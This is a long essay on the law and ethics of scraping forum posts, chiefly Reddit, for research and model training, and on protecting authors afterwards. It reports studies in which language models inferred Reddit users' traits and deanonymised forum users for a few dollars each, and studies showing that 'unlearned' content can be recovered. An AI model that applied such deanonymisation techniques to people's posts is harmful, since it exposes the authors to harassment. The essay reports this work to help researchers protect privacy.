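A contract binds only people who have accepted it. Someone who registers for a forum and ticks a box has plainly accepted its terms, but a visitor without an account may never have seen them. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit a data company from scraping public pages while logged out. A login therefore matters in contract law as well as under the CFAA, because a researcher usually has to accept the platform's terms to create an account.

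Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic may show how far such terms reach. In June 2025 Reddit sued in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped its content to train the chatbot Claude and had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Reddit made five claims under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (meddling with property, here Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition.

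Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, in which case the federal Copyright Act could override the state claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). In her view, Reddit's complaints about how Anthropic gained access, the burden on Reddit's servers, Reddit's privacy promises to its users and Anthropic's alleged misrepresentations were different from a complaint about copying protected text.

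Thompson's order decided only which court should hear the case, although it sounds like a verdict in places, such as where it says that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. Rijo points out that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain" and agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping.

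Other judges have been more willing to find that copyright law overrides a platform's claims. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, partly because X was using contract law to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. In Reddit v. SerpApi, Engelmayer dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition on similar grounds. The disagreement matters to researchers because fair use is no defence to breach of contract. If Reddit's approach succeeds, a university that scraped posts in breach of the terms could owe damages even if copyright law would have allowed the copying.

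Trespass claims depend largely on how the crawler affects the server. In 2000 a court stopped Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, from crawling eBay, even though its roughly 100,000 requests a day made up less than 2 per cent of eBay's traffic. Three years later, the California Supreme Court required proof of actual damage or impairment in a case about unwanted emails. A researcher who crawls slowly is therefore much less exposed to a trespass claim.

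### European rules on text and data mining

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining.

**Scientific research.** Universities, other research organisations and institutions such as libraries may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, which includes works freely available online. Copyright owners can't opt out of this exception, and contract terms that forbid such copying are unenforceable, so a forum's terms can't stop a university from relying on it. The university may keep the copies, stored securely, to verify its results. Running a laboratory doesn't make a company a research organisation, and a university can lose the exception for a project if a company that controls the university gets preferential access to the results.

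Everyone else, including companies, journalists and hobbyists, may also copy works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The obvious way to do this is with a rule in robots.txt, so a robots.txt file can remove a company's permission to copy in Europe, even though it has little force under section 1201 in the United States. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

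A German case tested both exceptions. LAION, a non-profit, had downloaded a photographer's picture from a stock-image site while building a free dataset of image links and captions. The site's terms prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that the research exception covered LAION, even though companies could later use the dataset to train commercial models. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It also found that the site's ban, written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Now that language models can read a page of terms, a court might decide differently about a recent download.

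Forums raise a further problem, because only copyright owners can make a reservation, and on Reddit users own the copyright in their posts. It's debatable whether a rule in Reddit's robots.txt file counts as the woman's reservation, particularly if she would have been happy for others to analyse her post.

Neither exception lets a researcher bypass a barrier, and EU law separately requires member states to ban circumventing effective technical protection. If a barrier prevents researchers from using the exception, the copyright owner is supposed to provide a way to use it, and national authorities can intervene if the owner doesn't. Owners may also protect the security of their servers, as long as they go no further than necessary. A European university blocked by a CAPTCHA therefore has a better legal argument for demanding access than an American one, but it must still request that access.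 The exceptions cover only copyright and related rights, so a team that satisfies them must still comply with the GDPR.

The United Kingdom has kept its own exception, which covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access. As in the EU, a contract can't override it.

### Whose interests the lawsuits protect

Most plaintiffs in these cases are companies defending their servers, their licensing income or their control over who may read their pages. These companies bring up the people who wrote the posts mainly to support their own arguments, and courts have differed widely in how much weight they give those arguments.

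In hiQ's case, LinkedIn said it was protecting its members. More than 50 million of them had used a setting that stopped LinkedIn from telling their contacts when they edited their profiles, and an employer who learned of an edit might guess that the member was looking for another job. The Ninth Circuit was unconvinced, because it thought people who left their profiles public had little expectation of privacy in them, and because LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a service that alerted them to profile changes.

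Reddit's argument about its users was more successful in 2026, when Engelmayer accepted that SerpApi and Perplexity had plausibly undermined the protection users get from being able to delete their posts. He reasoned that this ability helps people speak candidly about mental health, addiction, trauma and other sensitive subjects.

But Engelmayer was deciding whether Reddit had suffered an injury that allowed it to sue, and the injury he recognised was to Reddit's reputation. If Reddit settled with SerpApi for a licence fee, the woman would have no say in the terms. These doctrines also give her little protection against someone who meets no barrier. A student can download r/Anxiety from an old archive, deleted posts included, without logging in or passing a CAPTCHA, and publish everything sorted by author. Another student might break Reddit's terms to count how many posts appear each hour,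 without keeping any of the text. The second student is more likely to hear from Reddit's lawyers, though only the first has put the woman at risk.

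## Whether bypassing a barrier is ever justified, and what to do instead

Even if Reddit promised never to sue, a researcher whose crawler met a login page or a CAPTCHA should almost always stop rather than get past it without permission. The best exceptions are audits, in which outsiders check how a powerful platform behaves, but the case for them rarely extends to collecting training data.

### Reasons to stop

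Whoever runs a server can decide who may use it, and a researcher who bypasses a barrier overrides that decision. This is plainly wrong when a volunteer has blocked crawlers from a support group. The case is less clear when the woman who posted in r/Anxiety asks a team to include her posts but Reddit blocks the team's crawler. Reddit can refuse the use of its server, but whether she takes part is her decision. Even so, the team doesn't need to bypass the block, because she can copy her posts and send them.

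Bypassing a barrier also usually involves deception. A program poses as a person, or a researcher opens an account under an invented identity. One exception is a crawler that ignores robots.txt but openly gives its university's name and a contact address. People widely accept some deception in tests for discrimination. Civil rights groups send pairs of testers, alike except for their race, to ask a landlord about the same flat, and the researchers in Sandvig v. Barr wanted to run similar tests on job websites. Such a test wouldn't work if the testers revealed their purpose, and the person deceived is the one whose conduct is being tested. By contrast, a researcher who poses as a patient to read a support group deceives the people she ought to protect.

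The host pays for the extra traffic and for stronger defences, and members may have to solve harder CAPTCHAs. This burden can be serious for a volunteer with one server, but a crawler that slowly takes 1,000 pages from Reddit adds a trivial one. Server load doesn't explain every ban. Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, found that 14 of 116 social media sites prohibited even copying by hand.

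Finally, circumvention can lead a site to restrict access for everyone. When Huffman announced Reddit's move to mostly logged-in reading in October 2026, he wrote that the vast majority of unauthorised access happened through logged-out pages. Logged-out visitors made up about 60 per cent of Reddit's daily users in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*). Sarah Gilbert, who worked on the survey of Reddit users' views about research, warned that people who only read would lose access to communities at the heart of the site (Marketplace, 2026, *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience*).

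But Reddit had other reasons to make the change. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as others, which makes them more valuable to advertisers. Reddit is also closing its public API to researchers who registered and kept to its limits, so good behaviour doesn't guarantee continued access. One unnoticed crawler probably makes no difference to such decisions, but if many teams run crawlers on that reasoning, administrators can't tell them apart from commercial scrapers and have more reason to block them all.

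### Breaking the terms of service

A site's terms often prohibit scraping even where no technical barrier prevents it. Fiesler and colleagues examined the November 2017 terms of 116 sites and found rules on data collection at 91 of them. Sixty-three sites banned automated collection, 47 banned collection in general without naming a method, and 24 required permission from the site or its users. Some had more than one of these rules.

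None of the sites made an exception for academic research, and only four had rules that depended on the purpose of the collection. FetLife, a social network for people with sexual fetishes, was unusual in having a rule specifically about research, which required its operator's written consent. Somebody had evidently thought about research when writing that rule, so researchers should give it more weight than a standard list of banned tools, such as FetLife's separate ban on "spiders, robots, crawlers", which was nearly identical to those of three other sites.

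Fiesler and colleagues argue that terms of service alone can't settle whether collecting data is ethical, because most don't account for a study's purpose or the kind of data it needs. They imagine a platform that allows research only if researchers frame the findings in its favour. That rule might be legally valid, but a researcher who broke it would be hard to blame. A project can also follow the terms and still do harm. Samaritans Radar, an app that let Twitter users monitor their friends' tweets for signs of suicide risk, followed Twitter's rules, but the people it monitored had not consented, and the project closed after public pressure.

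There are still good reasons to respect terms of service. A researcher who ticks a box to open an account has promised to follow them, even if she had no chance to negotiate. Some ethicists add that terms create reasonable expectations among a site's members. Fiesler and colleagues doubt this, because most people don't read or understand the terms. However, their survey of terms predates the rush for AI training data and leaves out Reddit, which clearly bans scraping. A researcher can't claim that Reddit's rule is ambiguous, and if another site's rule is vague, she can ask what it means.

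### The case for getting past a barrier

Defenders of scraping point out that platforms restrict access to posts they did not write, often to sell them. Reddit earned $48 million from sources other than advertising, including data licences, in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent from a year earlier. Heer argues that the company isn't restricting access out of respect for its users' contributions and won't pay users for them.

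Users may discover too late that a barrier protects the site's interests rather than their own. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a health support site, found that a marketing firm's bot was copying its data and sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. As Fiesler and colleagues recount, users were alarmed to learn that the site was defending its ownership of the content, not their privacy. The site itself sold their data to researchers as part of its business.

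Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) makes a broader case against Reddit's suit over Google's search results. Its author, Mike Masnick, objects that Reddit holds no copyright in the posts and that the defendants collected them from Google, not Reddit. He accepts that scrapers can burden websites, but argues that an open web must let programs build on other services. He fears that search engines and archives could become unworkable if Reddit wins. A judge has since let Reddit's main claims continue, so his concern is plausible.

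Some of Reddit's users might agree with him. A user who has spent years answering strangers' questions about panic attacks may want as many people as possible to find her answers, including through an AI search engine that links to them. Most of Reddit's daily visitors read without logging in, and she may have been writing for them as much as for members, but she had no vote on whether to shut them out.

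These arguments are good evidence that Reddit represents its users poorly, but they don't entitle a scraper to represent them instead. In a press release about its motion to dismiss Reddit's suit, SerpApi (2026) criticised Reddit for making money from posts without users' knowledge or consent, and insisted that the posts belong to the people who wrote them. If they do, a company that wants the posts has more reason to ask those people. SerpApi also makes money from the posts, but it didn't mention any plan in the release to ask the users.

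The argument for audits is harder to answer because a platform may be the only source of evidence about its own conduct, and it has most reason to refuse the studies that could embarrass it. Fiesler and colleagues also worry that knowledge about a platform will be skewed if only researchers it approves can study it. They cite the Association for Computing Machinery's professional ethics code, which allows organisations to restrict access only in ways consistent with the code's other principles.

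### NYU's Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser plugin called Ad Observer. Users who chose to install it sent the researchers limited, anonymous information about the political ads they saw. The team published the results on a website, Ad Observatory, which reporters in several US states used in their election coverage.

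Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop using the plugin and take down its results. It closed the researchers' accounts in August 2021. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts* (2021), the closure came hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The institute was not a neutral observer, because its lawyers represented the researchers.

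Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the company had spent months offering the researchers access that protected privacy. He said that they had collected data by unauthorised means, and that Facebook acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC corrected him two days after the accounts closed. Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest".

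The privacy concern had some basis. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* points out that a browser extension can read whatever its user sees while logged in, which almost certainly includes some data from friends who never agreed to take part. But the plugin did not use all the access it had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rejected the claim of privacy problems in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, explaining that it had reviewed the code before recommending the plugin.

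Facebook's choice of what to shut down also weakens its explanation that the plugin was the danger. According to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, the company left the plugin running but closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use Facebook's own public research tools.

The researchers had a good case for continuing. Facebook had an interest in the outcome, and the volunteers had agreed to take part. Since 2018 the Knight Institute had been asking Facebook to make an exception in its terms for public-interest research and journalism, and more than 200 researchers supported that request in 2019. But the dispute was mainly about terms of service. The volunteers were already entitled to see every ad they shared, and Nieman Lab's *Facebook's threat to the NYU Ad Observatory* distinguishes the plugin from a script that visits websites by itself. The case therefore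 supports breaking a platform's terms during an audit much more strongly than it supports bypassing a login.

### Whether the audit argument covers training data

The public-interest argument for bypassing a barrier is weaker when a team wants training data than when it is auditing a platform. Auditors examine the platform itself, so it has a conflict of interest and its refusal carries less weight. A team that copies r/Anxiety to train a classifier needs the words of people who are not under scrutiny, and Reddit's bad motives for blocking the crawler don't reduce what the team owes those people.

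Auditors also need evidence that no other source can supply. Only Facebook's users could show which ads they were seeing, whereas a model can usually learn from other conversations. The model may perform worse without a particular forum's posts, but that alone doesn't make them indispensable.

What happens to the data afterwards also matters. Auditors can often record a few facts about each item, publish the totals and delete the rest, but a training set is more useful the longer a team keeps it and the more people can reuse it. It may therefore later be used for a different purpose, as happened with the academic data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

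The best argument against respecting every barrier is fairness. If researchers always do so, Google can pay for Reddit posts while a university with no money gets nothing, and the richest companies gain still more control over AI. This is a serious problem and a good reason to require platforms to admit researchers. But a team's lack of money doesn't make the people who wrote the posts more willing to share them. A project to prevent suicide might also do more good than any audit of advertising, but that doesn't show that the team needs this forum or should be the one to decide whether to bypass its barriers.

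The audit argument extends to training a model when the model is used to carry out the audit. For example, researchers who suspect that a platform ignores abuse reports written in Welsh may need to train a classifier on Welsh posts to measure this. The argument would cover training and testing that classifier, but not releasing the posts or reusing them in a chatbot.

### A test for exceptional cases

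A researcher who believes that her case is exceptional can work through these questions in order and stop at the first bad answer.

1. **Is the barrier protecting people or revenue?** If members rely on it to limit who reads their posts, she should stop. Where it protects both, she should treat it as protecting people unless her study leaves their posts alone.
2. **Is the need real?** She should be able to state what the study would find out and who needs to know. Wanting a bigger dataset is not enough.
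3. **Is there another route?** She should ask in writing, and consider volunteers, a smaller sample or work by hand. A route that is slow or expensive still counts.
4. **Who bears the harm?** It is easier to justify embarrassing the company under scrutiny than exposing members, overloading a volunteer's server or leaving a student to face a lawsuit.
5. **Would she disclose the method?** She should be willing to describe it to an ethics board beforehand and in the paper afterwards. Fiesler and colleagues note that fear of admitting a breach may discourage authors from mentioning terms of service at all, which leaves readers unable to judge what they did.

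In a hypothetical case, a team suspects that a large platform shows ads for illegal diet pills to 16-year-olds. The team wants to open test accounts registered to 16-year-olds and record the ads automatically, but the platform bans false accounts and uses a browser challenge to block automated programs. The team would collect no posts and contact no users, so bypassing the challenge would not expose any users. Parents and regulators need to know whether the platform shows these ads to minors, and the company has refused in writing to say.

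The team should first try recording the ads by hand from a dozen test accounts, which would break the terms but would not bypass the browser challenge. Automated recording would be defensible only if the hand count could not answer the research question and the team was prepared to disclose its method. Passing this ethical test would not protect the team in court, so the university should take legal advice and accept the risk itself.

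Another team wants two million posts from a members-only anxiety forum to make a classifier more accurate. The forum uses a login and a CAPTCHA, and its moderators have not answered the team's email. The plan fails at the first question because members rely on registration to keep casual readers and bots away. It would also do badly on the others, because the team hasn't shown that it needs this forum or approached a different one, and the members would suffer if the posts leaked. If the team would be embarrassed to explain its method to the moderators, it probably expects them to refuse.

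### Permitted routes in late 2026

| Route | Who is eligible | What it covers | Main limit | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's researcher programme | Academics whom Reddit accepts | Reddit content | Non-commercial use, and few places so far | Get explicit approval |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Independent researchers who study systemic risks in the EU | The largest platforms and search engines | Small forums are outside it | Only where the risk study needs it |
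| Stack Exchange dumps | Anyone with an account | Public questions and answers, many of them technical | Reuse requires attribution | The 2024 download terms exclude large language models |
| Commercial licence | Customers the platform accepts | Whatever the contract lists | Price, and the platform's restrictions | If the contract allows it |
| The forum owner's permission | Anyone who asks | One forum | The owner may refuse | If the owner agrees, with members' consent where needed |

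New projects can no longer use Reddit's public API. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that only partners with written agreements will be exempt from the final closure. Academics can try Reddit's own programme, but accounts of its progress differ. Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, reports a claim from an October 2025 conference talk that the programme had failed to materialise. OpenMined's undated *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* describes dozens of participants working on subjects such as health information and detecting AI-generated content, and announces plans for an outside board to approve data requests.

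OpenMined presents the programme as a way to analyse Reddit data while protecting users' privacy. The programme may not let researchers download the posts, so a team should check before applying whether it can train a model and take the trained model away.

Researchers who only need statistics may not need the posts at all. In *Exploring AusReddit*, Fleet describes a Queensland University of Technology collection of more than 131 million comments from 593 subreddits related to Australia. Researchers can search aggregate data derived from the collection, which runs up to January 2025.

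Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. Researchers have been able to request non-public data since 29 October 2025, and national regulators vet those requests. Publicly accessible data doesn't require that vetting, and non-profit groups outside universities can also qualify for access to it.

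The Commission has enforced this right, fining X €120 million in December 2025 partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. But Article 40 doesn't cover most forums. Reddit was not on the Commission's list in August 2024, when House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the company in support of giving US researchers access to platforms of any size. A team should check the current list before planning a study that relies on Article 40.

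Stack Exchange, the network that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, has long published its users' posts in bulk. Users license their posts under Creative Commons terms that allow even commercial reuse, if the reuser credits the author and shares adaptations under the same licence. In 2024 the company moved the downloads behind a login and asked people to agree not to use them for training large language models. Some contributors objected that it was restricting what they had chosen to share freely. A researcher who accepts the condition should keep to it, even if she agrees with the contributors. She could use the posts to study how programmers ask for help, but would need the company's permission to train a chatbot on them.

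**Commercial licences** are the main route for companies. Reddit requires a contract for any commercial use, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*, and Huffman says that these contracts let Reddit control what buyers do with the data. Some firms, such as Meltwater (2026), an official Reddit data partner, sell analysis based on this access. Such analysis may be enough to track opinions about a product, but it won't supply posts for training a classifier.

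For an independent forum, the simplest route is usually to ask the owner. The request should name the sections and dates the team wants, say whether the team will train a model or release anything, and give a date for deleting the posts. The owner may be able to export the data, which avoids crawling and lets moderators remove private sections or the posts of members who object. If the owner refuses, the team can try another forum or change the research question. It should report the refusal in its paper so that readers know which forums are missing from the data.

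## Protecting people after their posts are collected

Even a research team with permission for every post can expose the people who wrote them by quoting someone carelessly or releasing a dataset that strangers can search. Teams usually start by deleting usernames, but this protects people less than it seems to, because someone may still be able to trace the text to its author.

If a team removes the account name from the woman's post in r/Anxiety and publishes the rest, anyone who pastes a distinctive sentence into a search engine may find the original, along with everything else she posted from that account. Many datasets replace each username with a code, so that researchers can still tell which posts share an author. This doesn't stop anyone from combining details across posts.

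### Tracing disguised quotations

In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tested how well researchers hide the people they quote. He examined 22 research reports, of which three quoted Reddit posts word for word and 19 claimed to have reworded them. He searched for phrases of more than ten words using Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, which searched the Pushshift archive. He found original posts used in all three verbatim reports and in 11 of the 19 reworded ones. In total, he traced 38 of 41 verbatim phrases and at least 53 of about 135 reworded ones.

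Some of the rewording was very slight, such as a single adjective inserted into a twenty-word phrase. One report changed its quotations enough that none of the three search services found them, but it printed the thread titles, so Reagle could open the threads and look for the quotations there. Another team put the original quotations in its draft and swapped some in and out during revisions, and each member probably thought someone else had paraphrased them. Reagle also traced phrases in four reports to posts that users had since deleted.

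His sample was small, and he had to judge for himself how many search results to check. He knew of nobody who had been harmed by being quoted in a research report. But people can face harassment, or have to abandon an account they have used for years, even if nobody learns their legal name.

### What language models changed

A phrase search matches the words someone used, but a language model can also infer personal details from them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including location, age and income. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 85.5 per cent of the time with one guess and 95.2 per cent with three.

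"Right" means that the model's answers matched the labels the researchers had assigned by hand after reading the profiles. The users had not confirmed any of these traits. The researchers had also chosen subreddits where people were likely to mention personal details, so the model would probably have done worse on randomly selected threads.

Finding out who someone is goes further than guessing their town. Researchers had done it before, but mostly with structured data, for example by matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Doing it with forum posts took a skilled person hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can do this. In one experiment, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct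 identifiers, then had a model with web access look for each person. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

The other experiments matched profiles within a fixed set of candidates. The table's second column gives the share of people the models matched correctly, and the third gives the share of the models' matches that were correct.

| Task | People matched | Matches that were right |
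|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users by searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Find a LinkedIn user among 89,000 Hacker News users | 45.1% | 99% |
| Link a Reddit user's older and newer comments, at least a year apart | About a third | 99% |
| Link a Reddit user's posts in r/movies to those in smaller film subreddits | 2.8% | 99% |

In the LinkedIn test, an older method without language models matched 0.1 per cent of people at the same accuracy.

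These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile may reveal more in their posts than others do, and that two parts of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. A throwaway account with a single post also gives a model far less to compare. In the film test, at 90 per cent accuracy, the models matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Using a throwaway therefore still protects the woman, as long as she doesn't keep using the same one.

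Wrong matches can hurt people too. If someone used such a method to name 10,000 people in a mental health dataset with 99 per cent accuracy, about 100 of them would be linked to a stranger's posts about depression.

### What filtering left behind in CommonPool

Developers often promise to filter personal information out of a dataset before they release it. CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, is a useful test of that promise even though it isn't a forum dataset. Its makers ran a face detector over the images so that the download tool would blur faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1 per cent of the collection.

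Researchers who checked part of a large image collection found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also found 168 CVs and cover letters that they could match to real people's online profiles, which suggests at least 136,000 in the whole collection. Face blurring had missed an estimated 100 million or more images with human faces, though most of those faces were small. Some image files also contained the photographer's name and the exact place where the picture was taken. A team that collects pictures from a forum could store the same hidden details without noticing.

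The audit shows how difficult it would be to check a filter that removes names and numbers from text. The auditors' detection tool mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers, and they had to inspect what it flagged by hand. The audit doesn't measure how well such a filter works, because the dataset's makers had not tried to remove names and numbers from the captions. If 100,000 posts in a forum dataset contained a name or phone number, a filter that caught 99 per cent of them would still miss 1,000, and the team wouldn't know which posts those were.

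Hong and colleagues also distinguish data that anyone can reach from data that is "publicly available" in law. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, but a company that relies on people's own posts needs a reasonable basis for believing that those people made them available to the general public. California's exemption also excludes information shared with a restricted audience. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping can't meet this standard, because it collects pages without establishing who uploaded them or for whom. One website in their sample now shows a login page, and they could not tell whether it did when the crawler first visited.

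This argument is strong for a passport scan that has spread from one image site to another. It is weaker for the post in r/Anxiety because its author posted it publicly herself. It would be strong again if another member had copied her words there from a private group. Whichever law applies, a researcher who finds a public post should therefore ask who put it there.

### Safeguards for storage and release

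**Collecting fewer fields** limits what a leak can expose. To count posts about panic attacks each month, a team needs the text and the month, but not the username or the exact second of posting. If the team drops usernames completely, the same person's posts may end up in both the training and test data, which can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The team can avoid this by giving each author a random code, using the codes to split the data by author, and then deleting them. Random codes are safer than codes made by scrambling usernames with a standard formula, because an outsider could scramble a list of known usernames and compare the results.

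**Leaving out sensitive areas** such as r/SuicideWatch helps keep the most dangerous disclosures out of a general-purpose dataset of ordinary conversation. But people also describe their depression in r/relationships or r/personalfinance, and a team studying suicide can't leave out the subreddit it is studying. Removing subreddit names can also help, because a name such as r/Houston suggests where someone lives.

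**Filtering identifiers** stops people from searching a dataset for a name or phone number, but it misses subtler clues. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool over a set of Reddit comments to mask places, people, dates, ages and other details, then asked GPT-4 to guess the writers' traits again. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 43.9 per cent for the traits that human readers had found easiest to spot, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent for the hardest, because the tool had left slang and local references in place. Language models can also rewrite text to remove such clues, but Lermen and colleagues warn that even these methods leave some behind.

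**Restricting access** means the team knows who has the data and can ask them to delete it. The strictest version lets approved researchers analyse posts on the team's server without downloading them. An approved researcher could still misuse what she sees, and a hacker could still get in. A licence with no control over downloads is much weaker. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research but released it under a licence that allows commercial use. For some purposes, a team can avoid sharing real posts. Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles they studied private and published 525 synthetic examples. Lermen and colleagues didn't release their processed data or their matching code.

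**Releasing post identifiers** instead of text means other researchers must fetch each post from the forum, so they don't receive posts that have since disappeared. CommonPool similarly provides links instead of images. In April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the audited sample failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. About a fifth of the failures happened because the website refused access. But the captions remained in the dataset, and anyone who had already downloaded the images could keep them.

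On Reddit, someone with an old archive can use an identifier to read a deleted post, while an honest researcher may be unable to fetch even the surviving posts after the public API closes. A list of identifiers labelled "depressed" is also sensitive because it leads directly to the people concerned. The team cannot pass all responsibility to the website. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier collection of image links, one of its creators replied that the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images", but the links had made the records easier to find.

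Paraphrasing quotations is most effective if researchers try to trace the result themselves. One researcher Reagle interviewed kept swapping words and searching again until the original no longer appeared, and Reagle could not find any of that report's sources. Another had tested quotations in Google without limiting the search to Reddit, and Reagle traced 12 of 17. Sources were also harder to trace in reports that drew on a dozen or more subreddits than in those that named one subreddit and one year.

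Heavily paraphrasing posts changes the evidence. An audience of sociologists was upset to learn that quotations in a presentation were invented composites or altered versions of real ones. Researchers should explain in the paper what they changed and keep the originals in a secure file.

### Checking for deleted posts

To respect deletions, a team needs to keep each post's identifier, preferably apart from the text, and use it to check whether the post is still on the forum. If the author has deleted the post, the team removes its own copy, including backups and any files it made from the text. If the author has edited the post, the team replaces the old version or drops it. Under the rate limits Reddit set in 2023, a program could check a million posts in under two hours.

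A post may be missing because its author deleted it, a moderator removed it, or the whole subreddit went private. Reddit usually labels deleted and removed posts differently. If the team can't tell why a post is missing, it can set the post aside and check again later.

The best times to check for deleted posts are just before training a model and just before releasing anything, since both are hard to reverse. Waiting until posts are a few weeks old before collecting them also helps, because authors who delete a post usually do so early. Once Reddit closes its public API, a team will need another permitted way to check, such as a regular list of deletions from the company. Without one, the team should set an early date for destroying the text, because its copy will accumulate posts that people have tried to delete.

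### How withdrawn datasets survive

Deleting a post from the team's own server does not delete the copies that others have downloaded. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, tracked the use of two image datasets after their creators withdrew them in 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video for tracking people across several cameras. In a sample of a fifth of the relevant papers, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times in work published in 2020, and DukeMTMC 73 times.

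MS-Celeb-1M was still available on file-sharing and archive sites. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two datasets derived from it still contained its images. Many people had never used the originals because they preferred someone else's cleaned or cropped version. People who reused the data also didn't always keep its licence terms. MS-Celeb-1M's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on it, only three kept that restriction.

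The creators also gave people little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website was left with only filler text. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking ethics board rules, but not through the project's official channels. A researcher who found a copy of either dataset in 2020 could easily have missed the problems with it.

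Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, though its web search for the dataset's name could have missed others. A team that withdraws a forum dataset can speed up the decline by leaving a permanent notice at the original address. The notice should give the reason, ask people to delete their copies and name any derived datasets the team knows about. If the team kept a list of recipients, it can also write to them directly.

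### Why a model cannot simply forget a post

Deleting a post from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained on it. During training, the post slightly changed many of the model's internal numbers, and millions of other posts changed the same numbers, so the model contains no separate entry for that post.

The model may still be unable to reproduce her post, because language models memorise only some of their training text, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Researchers commonly test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage and checking whether it produces the next 50. Earlier work that Staab and colleagues cite found more memorisation in larger models and for text that appeared more often in the training data. A post that many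 sites have copied is therefore at greater risk of being memorised than one that appears once.

A match on this test can also be misleading. A model might complete "long-time lurker, first-time" with "poster" without having seen a particular post, because so many people write it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes comparing how likely the model is to produce the training text with how likely it is to produce similar text that was not in the training data. The match counts as evidence of memorisation only if the training text is much more likely.

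The surest way to remove a post's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. For a small classifier, this may take only a few hours, so a team has little reason to refuse. Retraining a large language model for one post is far too expensive, so researchers have developed "machine unlearning", which is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on the post.

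Current unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "unlearning", describes how rephrasing a question or asking it in another language can bring back supposedly forgotten content. Training the model a little further or compressing it to save memory can do the same. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering targeted information from the scores a model assigns to possible next words, with no extra training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports traces of such information inside models that had passed the standard tests of their output.

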